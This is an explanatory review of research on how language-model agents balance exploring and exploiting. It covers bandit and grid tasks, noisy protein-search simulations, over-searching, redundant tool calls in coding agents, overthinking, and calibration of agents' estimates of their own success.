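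Splitting a query budget into several shorter runs can help when success is unlikely and extra queries in a single run add little. For example, if a run of 48 queries succeeds 30% of the time and a run of 24 succeeds 20% of the time, two independent runs of 24 will succeed at least once 36% of the time. When a single run already does well, splitting may lower the success rate, as it did for GPT-5 on MaxSatSearch with three or four runs.

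The other remedy was to replace the history with a summary at regular intervals. The researchers tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. With 48 queries, the best-performing number of summaries raised its score from 0.33 to 0.62 on HillSearch, from 0.71 to 0.82 on TreeSearch and from 0.45 to 0.66 on MaxSatSearch. The summaries contained no new facts about the hidden values, but for HillSearch they listed the parts of the range the model hadn't examined and included a question about whether it was stuck near a local peak. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the advice to explore rather than from shortening the text.

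### Detecting errors from actions alone

The tests above measure under-exploration indirectly, through rewards or the number of options tried. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) classify individual moves without knowing why the agent made them. Their agents move around a grid looking for tasks, some of which they must complete before others. An agent learns what a cell contains only by entering it.

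At each step, the method lists the useful destinations. If no known task is ready to complete, the agent needs to enter a cell it hasn't seen. If the final task is ready, the agent should go to it. If other tasks are ready and some cells are still unseen, either is acceptable. A move is an error if it neither reaches a useful destination nor brings the agent closer to one. The error counts as an exploration error if the agent needed to explore, an exploitation error if it needed to complete a known task, and both if either would have been acceptable.

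This rule alone would miss an agent that paces back and forth between two destinations, because every step brings it closer to one of them. The method therefore calculates a "stale score" for the moves since the agent last made progress by entering a new cell or completing a task:

S = c + e + n

Here c is the number of loops in the agent's path, e counts passes along the same link between cells beyond the second, and n counts visits to the same cell beyond the second. When there is more than one useful destination, a move that raises S is an error even if it brings the agent closer to one of them. An agent can go down a dead end and come back without penalty, but it is penalized if it keeps retracing its steps.

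Across 13 models, the success rate fell almost in a straight line as the logarithm of the exploration error rose (R² = 0.947, where 1 is a perfect fit), but it had almost no relation to exploitation error (R² = 0.006). The task partly explains this difference, because an agent can't complete tasks it hasn't found. An exploration error is a move the agent wasted when it needed to find something new, so an agent that wanders for a long time can have a high error rate without having explored too little overall.

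Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a 100% success rate. In the second half of the task, Claude tended to go straight to the goal through cells it knew, while Gemini kept entering new cells on the way. Claude avoided unseen cells even when a route through them was equally long. Exploring them would have taken no extra steps, though the information was of little use if the agent already knew how to finish.

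GPT-4.1 succeeded 63% of the time with the standard prompt and 80% when the prompt included an extra sentence instructing it to prioritise exploration. Giving it an explicit record of the map and the tasks raised its success rate to 92.6% and shortened its successful runs from about 93 steps to 66. The record contained only what the agent had already learned, so much of its apparent failure to explore came from not keeping track of that information, as with the button averages for GPT-4.

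### Why models stay close to what they have seen

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on laboratory data instead of puzzles. The models chose experiments on proteins, chemical reactions and catalysts, and the researchers looked up the results in seven published or reconstructed datasets. Each model had ten rounds and chose three to ten experiments per round.

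The models discussed exploration in 92% of their written reasoning but kept choosing experiments similar to those already in their context. The strength of a model's stated intent to explore did not correlate with how novel its choices were. Only one other method in the comparison stayed closer to earlier experiments, and it was designed to change just one component of the best result so far.

Akke and colleagues call this a competence gap, because they think the models try to explore but can't tell which experiments would be most informative. Gemma 2, by contrast, had worked out which button to press and then pressed another. These two failures may need different remedies. Telling the models to explore didn't change their laboratory choices, though it had helped GPT-4.1 in the grid, probably because an unseen cell is easy to recognise. Giving the models a statistical tool that estimated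 the uncertainty of each experiment closed about half the gap between them and methods that seek out uncertainty.

When the researchers also removed the list of past experiments and let the models learn from them only through the tool, the models chose uncertain experiments about as often as Thompson sampling. The models had apparently been anchoring on the examples they were shown. But removing the list didn't clearly improve the experimental results, so exploring less than Thompson sampling wasn't always harmful. Removing it seemed to help more on datasets that rewarded a wide search than on those that rewarded small changes, though seven datasets were too few to be sure.

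### Models released since mid-2026

More recent models can explore effectively. *ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten systems an invented programming language with a misleading manual. One hidden rule changes whole numbers, so a command to print 100 prints 127. Each system could use up to 48 tool calls to run its own test programs, and then had to solve 70 problems without tools. In its best of three attempts, Claude Opus 5 went from solving 3.8% of problems before exploring to 89.0% afterwards, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 11.0% to 88.1%. With the same number of turns but no test results, no system solved more than 11.0%.

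GPT-5.6 Sol learned a lot from one good probe, a program that printed several items and slices from a list. Every value differed from what the manual predicted. These differences exposed the two rules that mattered most, and the model's score rose from 11.0% to 81.9% in that round.

The systems were unreliable, however. Kimi K3 finished one attempt at 5.7% and another at 79.0%. Nearly every attempt used the full budget, so counting probes would not have revealed the difference. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) examines a related problem, in which agents divide noisy measurements badly between testing new options and retesting old ones.

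Zhang and colleagues also changed the rules of a formal logic. Systems that were given the new rules solved at least 95.7% of the problems. When systems had to discover the rules by exploring, none solved more than 81.0%. They clearly missed useful rules, but without a benchmark policy it is hard to say how many they should have found in the time available.

*Openhagen Worlds* (2026) does include such a benchmark. In a pilot on its hardest group of discovery tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 71 of 84 in the Codex harness at a high reasoning setting, while the benchmark's oracle solved 79. This gap is much smaller than GPT-5's on TreeSearch, although the tasks are different.

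Leading models still fail most episodes of *RoboQuest* (2026), a set of robot tasks in which agents must search, inspect and test physical objects to find hidden information. The models can reliably carry out the movements once they have that information. *RoboQuest* traces the failures of GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol mostly to poor exploration and decisions, not to dropped objects or missed grasps.

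### Are the tests fair?

One objection is that the tasks are artificial. JafariRaviz and colleagues deliberately placed attractive traps near the start, and nobody knows how often real work has that structure. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) suggests that the frequency varies a great deal. It analyzes failed runs by research agents on benchmarks that require gathering information to answer questions. Choosing a poor search direction caused about 78% of failures on BrowseComp but only about 6% on GAIA, where agents more often made mistakes when putting together an answer.

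Artificial tasks also remove the background knowledge that helps a model decide where to look. When Park and colleagues replaced their meaningless symbols with the steps of a pasta recipe, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's stayed at 25%. Familiar names can also mislead models; *Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that option names biased how they explored. The laboratory study is the best answer to the objection about missing knowledge, since its models could use real chemical knowledge and still stayed close to earlier experiments.

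Critics can also point out that the models often lack ordinary tools. In the three trap tasks, a model could only name its next query. A coding agent with a command line could write the benchmark algorithm and probably match its score. That works when a program can list the options and measure the results, but not when the agent has to think of possible causes for a fault. Tools and records reduce under-exploration, as the GPT-4.1 results show, but the laboratory models remained too cautious even with a statistical tool.

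A record's usefulness also depends on the exploration behind it. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let models explore simulated environments for up to 100 steps without a task, then had a second agent use what they found. The models left much of each environment unexplored, and poor exploration sometimes made the second agent less successful than it would have been without help.

The strongest objection to the bandit tests is that a greedy choice can be right when little time remains. In the five-button test, a model that abandons the best button after 100 of 500 rounds loses about 80 successes. Trying each of the other four buttons 40 times would have lost 32, so more exploration would have been worthwhile. But over 50 rounds, a model that never finds the best button loses 10 successes, and a long search could easily lose more.

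UCB, the benchmark, can explore too much when there are few rounds. With 20 buttons and 50 rounds, it uses 20 rounds to try each button once, and the larger Gemma 2 models had lower regret. Schmied and colleagues treat this result as an artefact of the short horizon. But if an agent has only 50 rounds, the greedier strategy is better.

That defence doesn't apply to TreeSearch, because low values along the way don't reduce the score. Two queries on each of the six branches would have identified every trap. The model would then have had 24 of its 36 queries left, and would have needed only ten of them to reach the end of a good branch.

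## Do they also explore too much?

Language-model agents also over-explore, meaning they probe more than a benchmark policy would in the same task. They reread files, repeat tests that have already passed and look up facts they could have recalled. An agent can do this while ignoring paths it has never tried, so a single run may contain both over-exploration and under-exploration.

*Explore or Confirm?* studies this by fixing the number of measurements an agent can make. Every measurement is a probe, so the agent can't change how much it explores in total. It can only choose whether to test something new or re-test something it has already measured.

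### Sixty noisy measurements

The task simulates a laboratory's search for a better protein. Each candidate is a string of four letters, each chosen from 20, so there are 160,000 candidates. Their true values are hidden from the agent. The agent orders four measurements in each of 15 rounds and then nominates one candidate. The agent's score is that candidate's true value.

Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of about 7.3% of the true value, and about 15% of measurements fail. Only the top 7% of candidates are viable. If the agent orders any other candidate, the simulation rejects the order and the agent has to choose a replacement. After three rejected replacements, the agent loses that measurement.

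In the main version, a computer-generated table supplies the true values. The agent starts from a candidate with a value of 6.87, and the best candidate has a value of 8.76. Two other versions use published data on real proteins, GB1 and PhoQ, with the letters scrambled so that a model can't recall the answer. The five models had no tools, and their only memory was the list of past orders and readings in the prompt.

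Three scripted rules serve as the benchmark. The guessing rule re-tests its best candidate a fixed number of times per round and uses its other measurements on candidates that differ from that one by a single letter. The model-guided rule estimates how much each letter adds to the value and orders the candidates with the best estimates. It re-tests one leading candidate per round, except in the last three rounds, when it re-tests its top four. The informed rule works like the guessing rule but is also given the list of viable candidates, which the models don't have. After the runs, the researchers set the number of re-tests for the guessing and informed rules to whatever worked best in each version, an advantage the models also lacked.

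| Model or rule | Generated: re-tests | Generated: final pick | GB1: re-tests | GB1: final pick | PhoQ: re-tests | PhoQ: final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 | 63% | 1.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 | 64% | 2.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 | 90% | 0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 | 24% | 2.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 | 15% | 1.72 |
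| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 | 1% | 2.05 |
| Model-guided rule | 38% | 7.93 | 23% | 5.61 | 25% | 1.89 |
| Informed rule | 23% | 8.00 | 0% | 6.02 | 0% | 2.63 |

On the generated values, the researchers treat the range between the guessing and model-guided rules, 24% to 38%, as a reasonable share of re-tests. Three models were far above this range, GPT-6.1 Sol was slightly above it and Gemini 3.1 Pro was below it. All five picked worse candidates than the guessing rule did, improving on the starting candidate by only 75% to 89% as much.

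The models wasted some re-tests by measuring the starting candidate again, even though the prompt had given its true value. In a larger set of runs with the same prompt, excluding these repeats lowered the three highest re-testing shares to between 63% and 70%.

### Exploration loss and selection loss

An agent can end up with a poor candidate because it never measured a better one, or because it measured a better one and nominated another. If V is the true value of a candidate, the two losses are

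exploration loss = V(best candidate that exists) − V(best candidate measured)

selection loss = V(best candidate measured) − V(candidate nominated)

Together they make up the whole shortfall. Re-testing reduces the selection loss by averaging out the noise. Suppose one candidate is worth 8.0 and another 7.5. The worse one looks better about 27% of the time with one reading of each and about 11% of the time with four, but the six extra readings could have tested six new candidates.

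The guessing rule had an exploration loss of 0.67 and a selection loss of 0.23. The three heavy re-testers chose almost perfectly among the candidates they had measured, with selection losses of 0.02 to 0.12, but their exploration losses were 0.94 to 1.04. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the guessing rule, with a loss of 0.70, but its selection loss was 0.38. In 78% of its runs, it nominated a candidate it had measured only once.

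The share of re-tests alone is not enough to judge a search. GPT-6.1 Sol re-tested only slightly more than the model-guided rule, but its exploration loss was 0.93, close to that of those that re-tested heavily.

### Why a list of candidates helped

The researchers tried three aids on the models that re-tested heavily, each based on a different explanation. One was a summary of each candidate's average and standard error, in case the models were losing track of their results. A similar summary had helped GPT-4 in the button task, but here it changed the share of re-tests by less than five percentage points, and for Opus 4.7 the share rose. A note explaining how the values depended on the letters had an equally small effect.

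The third aid was a list of ten untried candidates that each differed by one letter from one of the agent's three best, ranked by a simple statistical model of the agent's readings. The list cut re-testing by 18 points for Opus 4.7, 26 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31 for DeepSeek V3.1. Unlike a summary, it gave the agent new options. Without it, the models had to invent every new string, and in the larger set of runs the simulation rejected about 72% of their attempts.

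The list helped most on GB1, where Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 had spread their 60 measurements over an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates. With the list, the value of their final picks rose by more than three units. On the generated values, both models found better candidates but were worse at choosing among them, and for DeepSeek V3.1 the two effects roughly cancelled out.

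A shortage of ideas can't explain all the re-testing. Even with the list, the three models used more than half of their measurements on re-tests. In a separate one-round test, every new string was valid and the prompt stated that readings were exact, so repeating a measurement could add no information. Opus 4.7 still used 24% of its measurements on repeats, Gemini 2.5 Flash 45% and DeepSeek V3.1 56%.

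Re-testing less helps only if the agent has better candidates to test instead. With reasoning turned on, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash re-tested 7 to 12 points less and tried more candidates, but their final picks got worse, mainly because the new candidates were poor.

Gemini 3.1 Pro needed to re-test its leading candidates more. The researchers replayed its runs but used the last round to re-test its top three candidates, which recovered about 23% of its selection loss. By then the model had dozens of candidates it had measured only once, and four measurements could re-check only a few. The researchers recommend re-testing a leading candidate in every round as well as at the end.

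They also trained a small policy by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. On the generated values, the policy beat all five models and roughly matched the guessing rule, although only about 9% of its measurements were re-tests, mostly retries of failed orders. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share was higher, at 14%. A share below the scripted range is therefore not an error in itself, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's selection loss is better evidence against it than its share of re-tests.

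### When re-testing is worthwhile

On the two proteins, GB1 and PhoQ, the best scripted rule re-tested almost nothing, so even Gemini 3.1 Pro re-tested more than that rule did. Re-testing is less useful there because the best candidates are further apart. The top ten generated values span 0.32 standard deviations of the measurement error, so a single reading often ranks them in the wrong order. The top ten span 2.95 standard deviations on GB1 and 6.80 on PhoQ. Re-testing began to help the guessing rule only when the researchers raised the noise to about four times its realistic level on PhoQ and eight times on GB1.

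The answer also depends on how much of the budget each test uses. In the simulation, a new candidate uses as much as a re-test, and a rejected order usually uses nothing. A real laboratory has to make each new protein before measuring it, and may use up a test well before discovering that the protein doesn't work. New candidates then take more resources than re-tests, so more re-testing could be sensible. Re-tests can also reveal that an instrument has drifted, which the simulation leaves out.

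### Thinking instead of trying

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, examined about 3,900 attempts by 19 models to fix issues from SWE-bench Verified. They define overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. An overthinking agent does too much of its exploring by thinking instead of trying things. It may keep planning without acting, issue several dependent commands without waiting for the first result, or give up because it predicts that a fix won't work.

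Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored each run from 0 to 10 for these patterns without knowing whether the fix had succeeded. Across the reasoning models, the success rate was about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point. Smaller models tended to score higher and may have failed for other reasons, so this correlation doesn't prove that overthinking caused the failures.

OpenAI's o1 had a slightly worse average overthinking score at low reasoning effort (2.8) than at high effort (2.4), so the score doesn't simply measure the amount of thought. But it did help predict success. At low effort, o1 solved 21.0% of issues for $400. Running it twice and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score solved 27.3% for $800, close to the 29.1% solved at high effort for $1,400.

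The scoring assumes that feedback is quick and safe to get, and that an agent should usually get some before planning further. That is reasonable when a test takes seconds and runs on a private copy of the code. If each trial takes a day or could damage something, planning for longer may be better.

### Switching too early and stopping too late

A model can also waste its reasoning by starting many ideas and finishing none. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, using QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, two models that show their reasoning. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, wrong answers contained 418% more changes of approach than correct ones and 225% more tokens. Hard problems would produce this pattern even if switching did no harm, so Wang and colleagues also checked whether the abandoned ideas could have worked. They gave two other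 models each idea along with the correct answer, and asked whether the idea could lead to that answer. More than 70% of wrong answers contained at least one idea that passed this test.

They then scored each wrong answer by the share of its text that came after the first good idea:

underthinking score = 1 − (tokens up to the end of the first good idea)/(all tokens)

In one example, the model's first idea was good and ended after 411 tokens, but the model went through 25 ideas and wrote 7,681 tokens in total without solving the problem. This response's score was 0.95.

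The 70% figure may be too high. In a check on 55 bad ideas, the judging models wrongly accepted about 18%. If their errors were independent, an answer with ten ideas, all bad, would have an 87% chance of getting at least one accepted.

An intervention gives stronger evidence that the models were switching ideas too early. When the researchers made words such as "alternatively" less likely during the first 600 tokens of each idea, QwQ's accuracy on the competition problems rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 73.8% to 74.8%. Telling DeepSeek-R1 in the prompt to finish every idea didn't help. Switching too early resembles the problem of weak tests in the archive method, where it took two tests in a row to change the decision. *SmartSwitch* (2025) adds that switching is useful when an idea has failed but harmful when done hastily.

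Other models keep reasoning after they reach the answer. *DyCon* (2026) found that the correct answer typically first appears in the first third to half of the reasoning. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) compares the full reasoning with the shortest opening part that gives the right answer, and distinguishes extra reasoning that is merely wordy from that which does harm.

These benchmarks rely on hindsight, because they assume an ideal reasoner that recognises a correct answer or a promising idea as soon as it appears. A real model may have good reason to check its first answer, just as the coding agent should spend ten minutes testing a method it is 90% sure of. The amount of text after the first correct answer is therefore an upper limit on the waste.

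### Needless searches and tool calls

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) say a model over-searches when further searches add to the cost but no longer produce more correct responses. About half of their 1,188 questions, such as how many eggs tigers lay, had no answer, and the correct response was to decline.

As the limit on searches for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at a limit of about seven, but it declined to answer unanswerable ones less and less often. Across nine models, access to search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered the rate of correct refusals from 54.7% to 47.7%. Web pages and encyclopedias mostly record what people know, so only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there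 was no answer.

To include the cost, Xie and colleagues divide total cost by the number of correct responses. The cost of a question is

tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches

with weights based on typical prices. For o4-mini, the cost per correct response rose from 722 to 1,020 with search. But this is an average, and the decision to search depends on what each additional correct response costs. By the same figures, search gave o4-mini about four more correct responses per 100 questions, at a cost equivalent to about 5,500 written tokens each. That may be cheap for a medical question and expensive for a quiz. The gain would also be larger with fewer unanswerable questions.

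Prompts with examples of when to decline raised the average rate of correct refusals in six models from 50.2% to 63.4%, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.6%.

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested whether models call tools when they need them. They first had each model attempt school mathematics problems eight times without tools, and called a problem simple for that model if it succeeded at least half the time. Six leading models averaged 0.53 tool calls on simple problems and 0.58 on complex ones. With tools, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 86.4% on simple problems and rose from 16.4% to 46.0% on complex ones. The split probably exaggerates both changes, because lucky or unlucky attempts could determine a problem's group, and a second set of attempts would tend to be less extreme even without tools. This can't explain why the models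 called tools almost equally often in both groups.

A tool can also hurt performance when the model doesn't call it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) gave six models questions they could answer unaided and offered them a related tool. With the tool available, the share of questions they answered fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called the tool in fewer than 8% of trials, yet its share fell from 99.4% to 23.4%.

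### Repeated checks in coding agents

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated work in 1,200 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They counted reads of lines that a single earlier read had already returned, tests that the agent reran before changing the code, and scripts that nearly duplicated earlier ones. At least one of these appeared in 79% to 98% of tasks, depending on the model and harness, and together they made up 7% to 23% of the cost. In one run, Claude Code ran the same test eight times in the same incorrect way and kept getting the same error.

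This benchmark treats anything one part of the agent has read as known to the whole agent. About half of Claude Code's redundant reads happened because a helper agent had read the code and given the main agent only a summary. The main agent had never seen those lines, so reading them could be sensible, and the waste came from how the harness divided the work.

Hu and colleagues reduced costs by 8% to 42% in six of eight settings by adding seven general principles to the prompt, with little effect on success rates. The principles included forming a specific hypothesis before reading code and rerunning a test only after a code change or new evidence. A specialised search tool cut Claude Code's redundant reads by more than 75% but increased its total cost, partly because the tool returned far more text per query.

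A check, like any probe, can be worthwhile even if it changes nothing, as long as its result could have changed the agent's decision. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports that when agents repeatedly reviewed their own fixes, 78% to 85% of the reviews led to no change in the code. The reviews could still have been worthwhile if the rest corrected serious mistakes. The same paper's search method runs each bug test on both the original and the fixed code, and gives no credit to a test that passes on both, since it can't show whether the fix worked. The clearest waste is a check that repeats settled facts. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), for example, a model that had passed every test went through the requirements again to be "absolutely confident".

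Agents can also read too little, as Gemini 3 Pro did in *SWE-Milestone* (2026), which tests agents on a long series of changes to the same software. In that test, agents that read and searched more tended to do better.

### How one agent makes both errors

An agent can re-check what it knows while neglecting what it hasn't tried because old options are easier to think of than new ones. The files, tests and candidates it has already used are in its context, so it can repeat one by copying a line, but it has to come up with a new option itself. This fits the results of the protein task, where a list of untried candidates changed the models' behaviour far more than a summary of those already tried.

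Coding agents show a similar imbalance. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) gave agents a series of requests on the same project. The agents read 83.6% of the relevant existing code on the first request but only 35.4% on the fifth. In a separate experiment by Hu and colleagues, agents often reread code they had already seen. Together, these results suggest that a count of file reads can fail to show whether agents are missing relevant code or rereading code unnecessarily.

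The same model may also stop too soon on one problem and too late on another. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) found that one agent design sometimes reasoned too much and sometimes too little, on both mathematics problems and multi-step research tasks. Whenever it reasoned too little, its answer was wrong or incomplete.

A fixed routine also produces both errors. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) found that some agents always test or always retrieve, regardless of the resources it takes. Suppose an agent can answer 80 of 100 questions without searching, and it searches half the time whether or not it needs to. It makes 40 needless searches and skips 10 that it needed. Telling it to search half as often cuts the needless searches to 20 but raises the number of missed ones to 15. To reduce both, the agent has to decide whether to search based on whether it can already answer the question.

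Zeng and colleagues found that this connection was weak. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls on problems it could solve more than 90% of the time unaided, but often made none on problems it solved less than 20% of the time. They attribute this partly to models misjudging what they know and partly to training that rewards only correct final answers and so doesn't penalize unnecessary calls. In their experiments, the number of turns with tool calls rose by 65% during such training. Rewarding efficiency as well cut tool calls by 61% to 67% without reducing accuracy.

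A model's internal state may show whether it needs a tool better than its behaviour does. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that prompts against unnecessary calls also suppressed necessary ones. Deciding when to call a tool from a signal inside the model cut calls by 38% while lowering accuracy by only 1.7%. The best alternative cut calls by 4.2% at a similar accuracy.

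## Can agents be taught to weigh the cost of exploring?

To avoid exploring too little or too much, an agent has to compare the cost of each probe with its likely benefit. Researchers have tried giving models the probabilities and costs, and training them with rewards that depend on how they explore. Both approaches have improved small models' decisions on short tasks, although some of the gains are modest.

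### Giving the agent its priors

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave probabilities and costs to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Their simplest task is a version of Pandora's problem in which exactly one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can check a box or commit to one, which ends the game. Unlike the searcher in Weitzman's rule, it can commit to a box it hasn't checked. Each check multiplies its eventual reward by a discount γ between 0 and 1, so if γ is 0.6, the prize is worth 0.6 after one check and 0.36 after two.

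The researchers ran 100 games with different priors and discounts, and compared the model's moves with the best plan.

| What the model had | Games that matched the best plan | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither priors nor written reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| Written reasoning only | 23% | 0.476 |
| Priors only | 20% | 0.436 |
| Priors and written reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
| Best plan | 100% | 0.649 |

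The rise from 23% to 94% comes mostly from giving the model the priors, because it can't find the best plan by reasoning alone. In one game, the boxes had probabilities of 4%, 68% and 28%, and γ was 0.2. Without the priors, the model assumed that all three were equally likely and sensibly decided to guess at once, but it couldn't know which box to pick.

The low score with priors but no reasoning is more informative because it shows that the model needed both the priors and a chance to calculate with them. In the same game, the model without reasoning checked the least likely box, then the most likely, and then guessed the third. This plan is worth about 0.05 on average, while guessing the most likely box immediately is worth 0.68.

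### When to stop checking boxes

According to Ding and colleagues, the best plan is to commit to the likeliest box if its probability is above γ and to check it otherwise. This rule is exact for two boxes, because one check always reveals where the prize is, so checking is worth γ. With three boxes, a failed check can leave the agent uncertain, so checking is worth less than γ.

The algorithm in their appendix allows for this. If q is the probability of the likeliest box, and V is the value of continuing after that box turns out to be empty, then committing is worth q and checking is worth

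γ(q + (1 − q)V)

The agent should therefore commit when

q ≥ γV/(1 − γ + γV)

Suppose the priors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and γ is 0.6. Committing to the first box is worth 0.50. If the agent checks it and finds it empty, the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4, so V is 0.6. Checking first is worth 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.48. The agent should commit, but under the simple rule it would check, because 0.5 is below 0.6. The correct threshold is about 0.47.

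Since V can't exceed 1, the correct threshold can't exceed γ, so the simple rule's only error is checking too often. The loss can be larger than in this example. With three equally likely boxes and a γ of 0.4, guessing at once is worth 0.333, while following the simple rule is worth 0.267. The mistake doesn't affect the scores in the table, because the researchers used the algorithm to calculate them.

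### Answering from memory or looking it up

Agents rarely receive their priors ready-made, so the researchers also tested tasks where they had to estimate them. In one, Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 questions about little-known facts. It could answer from memory or first retrieve a document, which multiplied its reward by a γ drawn at random between 0.1 and 0.65. If a is its chance of being right from memory and b its chance after retrieval, it should retrieve when

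γb ≥ a

The model was right 57.8% of the time when it always retrieved. If we use that figure for b and set γ to 0.5, retrieval is worth 0.578 × 0.5 = 0.289. The model should then retrieve if it has a 20% chance of being right from memory, and answer directly if it has a 35% chance. If γ is 0.3, retrieval is worth only 0.173, so the model should answer directly in both cases.

The model's stated confidence was a poor guide to its chance of answering correctly from memory. Its expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, was 0.618. The model was right from memory only 22.6% of the time, so its stated confidence probably averaged more than 80%. Retrieval was never worth more than about 0.38 in this task, so a model that acted on that confidence would almost never retrieve.

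Ding and colleagues corrected the estimates with isotonic regression. This method uses questions with known answers to replace each stated confidence level with the accuracy observed around that level, and it keeps the estimates in the same order. The calibration error fell to 0.029, but giving the model the corrected estimates raised its average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293.

This is partly because good calibration doesn't require much information about individual questions. A model that rated its chances at 22.6% on every question would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't distinguish the questions that needed a document from those that didn't. Using only the average accuracies and the discount, it could earn about 0.26, compared with up to about 0.39 for a model that could identify exactly which questions it could answer from memory. Recalibration corrects the scale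 of the model's confidence, but it can't separate two questions that the model rated equally.

### Testing a file before reading it

The third task required the model to write code that read a data file and answered a question about it. The model wasn't told which character separated the columns, which marked quotations, or whether to skip the first row. It could test any of these settings or run its code and check the output. Each test multiplied the reward by one discount factor, and each run of the code multiplied it by another.

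The file's name gave clues about its format. Ding and colleagues trained a tiny separate model to estimate the probability of each possible format setting from the name, and it predicted about 67% of the settings correctly. No model could have done much better, because the researchers had chosen the true settings partly at random.

With three such settings, the most likely combination is right about 30% of the time. Suppose each test multiplies the reward by 0.8 and each run of the code multiplies it by 0.89, so two runs reduce it about as much as one test. Testing all three settings and then running the code gives a reward of 0.46. Running the code first, and testing all three settings only if it fails, gives 0.56 on average. If one run instead reduces the reward as much as four tests, testing first is better, at 0.21 compared with 0.18.

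Reinforcement learning alone didn't teach the model when to test first. After training, it always ran a test before running the code for the first time, whatever the relative costs, and its average reward was 0.259. A model trained with the estimated priors in its prompt sometimes ran the code first, and its average reward was 0.268. Its advantage was 0.022 when a run cost half as much as a test and 0.012 when the two cost the same. When a run cost two or four times as much as a test, the difference was not statistically significant, which makes sense because testing first is usually right at those costs.

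The benefit also depended on the quality of the priors. When the researchers corrupted the priors so that they identified only 52% of settings correctly, the reward fell to 0.251, below that of the model with no priors. Confidently wrong priors reduced it to 0.203. These averages don't support Ding and colleagues' claim that noisy predictors still help. An agent with unreliable estimates may do better with a fixed routine.

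### Predicting the agent's own success

On a long task, one of the most important probabilities is the chance that the default path will succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested how well models estimate it. They had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks, in runs of up to about 15 minutes, and asked a second agent using the same model to review the finished work and estimate the chance that it had succeeded. The average estimate for GPT-5.2-Codex was 73%, but the model succeeded 35% of the time. For Gemini 3 Pro, the average estimate was 77% and the success rate was 22%. For Claude Opus 4.5, they were 61% and 27%.

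This kind of overconfidence makes an agent explore too little. Suppose a probe might reveal a method that is certain to work. If the agent thinks its default path has a 73% chance of success, the discovery seems to add only 27 percentage points. If the true chance is 35%, the discovery actually adds 65 points, so the agent's exploration threshold will be 2.4 times what it should be. Overconfidence about the untested method makes the agent explore too much.

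The average error is easy to correct if the agent has a record of past results. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a simple rescaling cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But the models were also poor at telling successes from failures. When they reviewed finished work, the three models had AUROC scores between 0.51 and 0.58, and random guessing would score 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure.

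Claude's estimates of its chance of success during a run weren't much more useful. They fell on average from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but they fell at least as far in successful runs as in failed ones. An agent that abandoned a path whenever its confidence dropped would therefore give up good paths as readily as bad ones.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs rather than judge whether the work was correct raised Claude's AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. These reviews cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23, so an agent should also weigh the cost of a more careful estimate.

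Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a model to make better estimates. At every step of a simulated household task, Qwen2.5-7B stated the probability c that its current attempt would succeed. Part of its reward was

1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true probability is p, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)². This is highest when c equals p, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating.

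Training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of the improvement came from learning that most attempts fail. The model also got better at ranking its chances of success. Among the 10% of early steps where it was most confident, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

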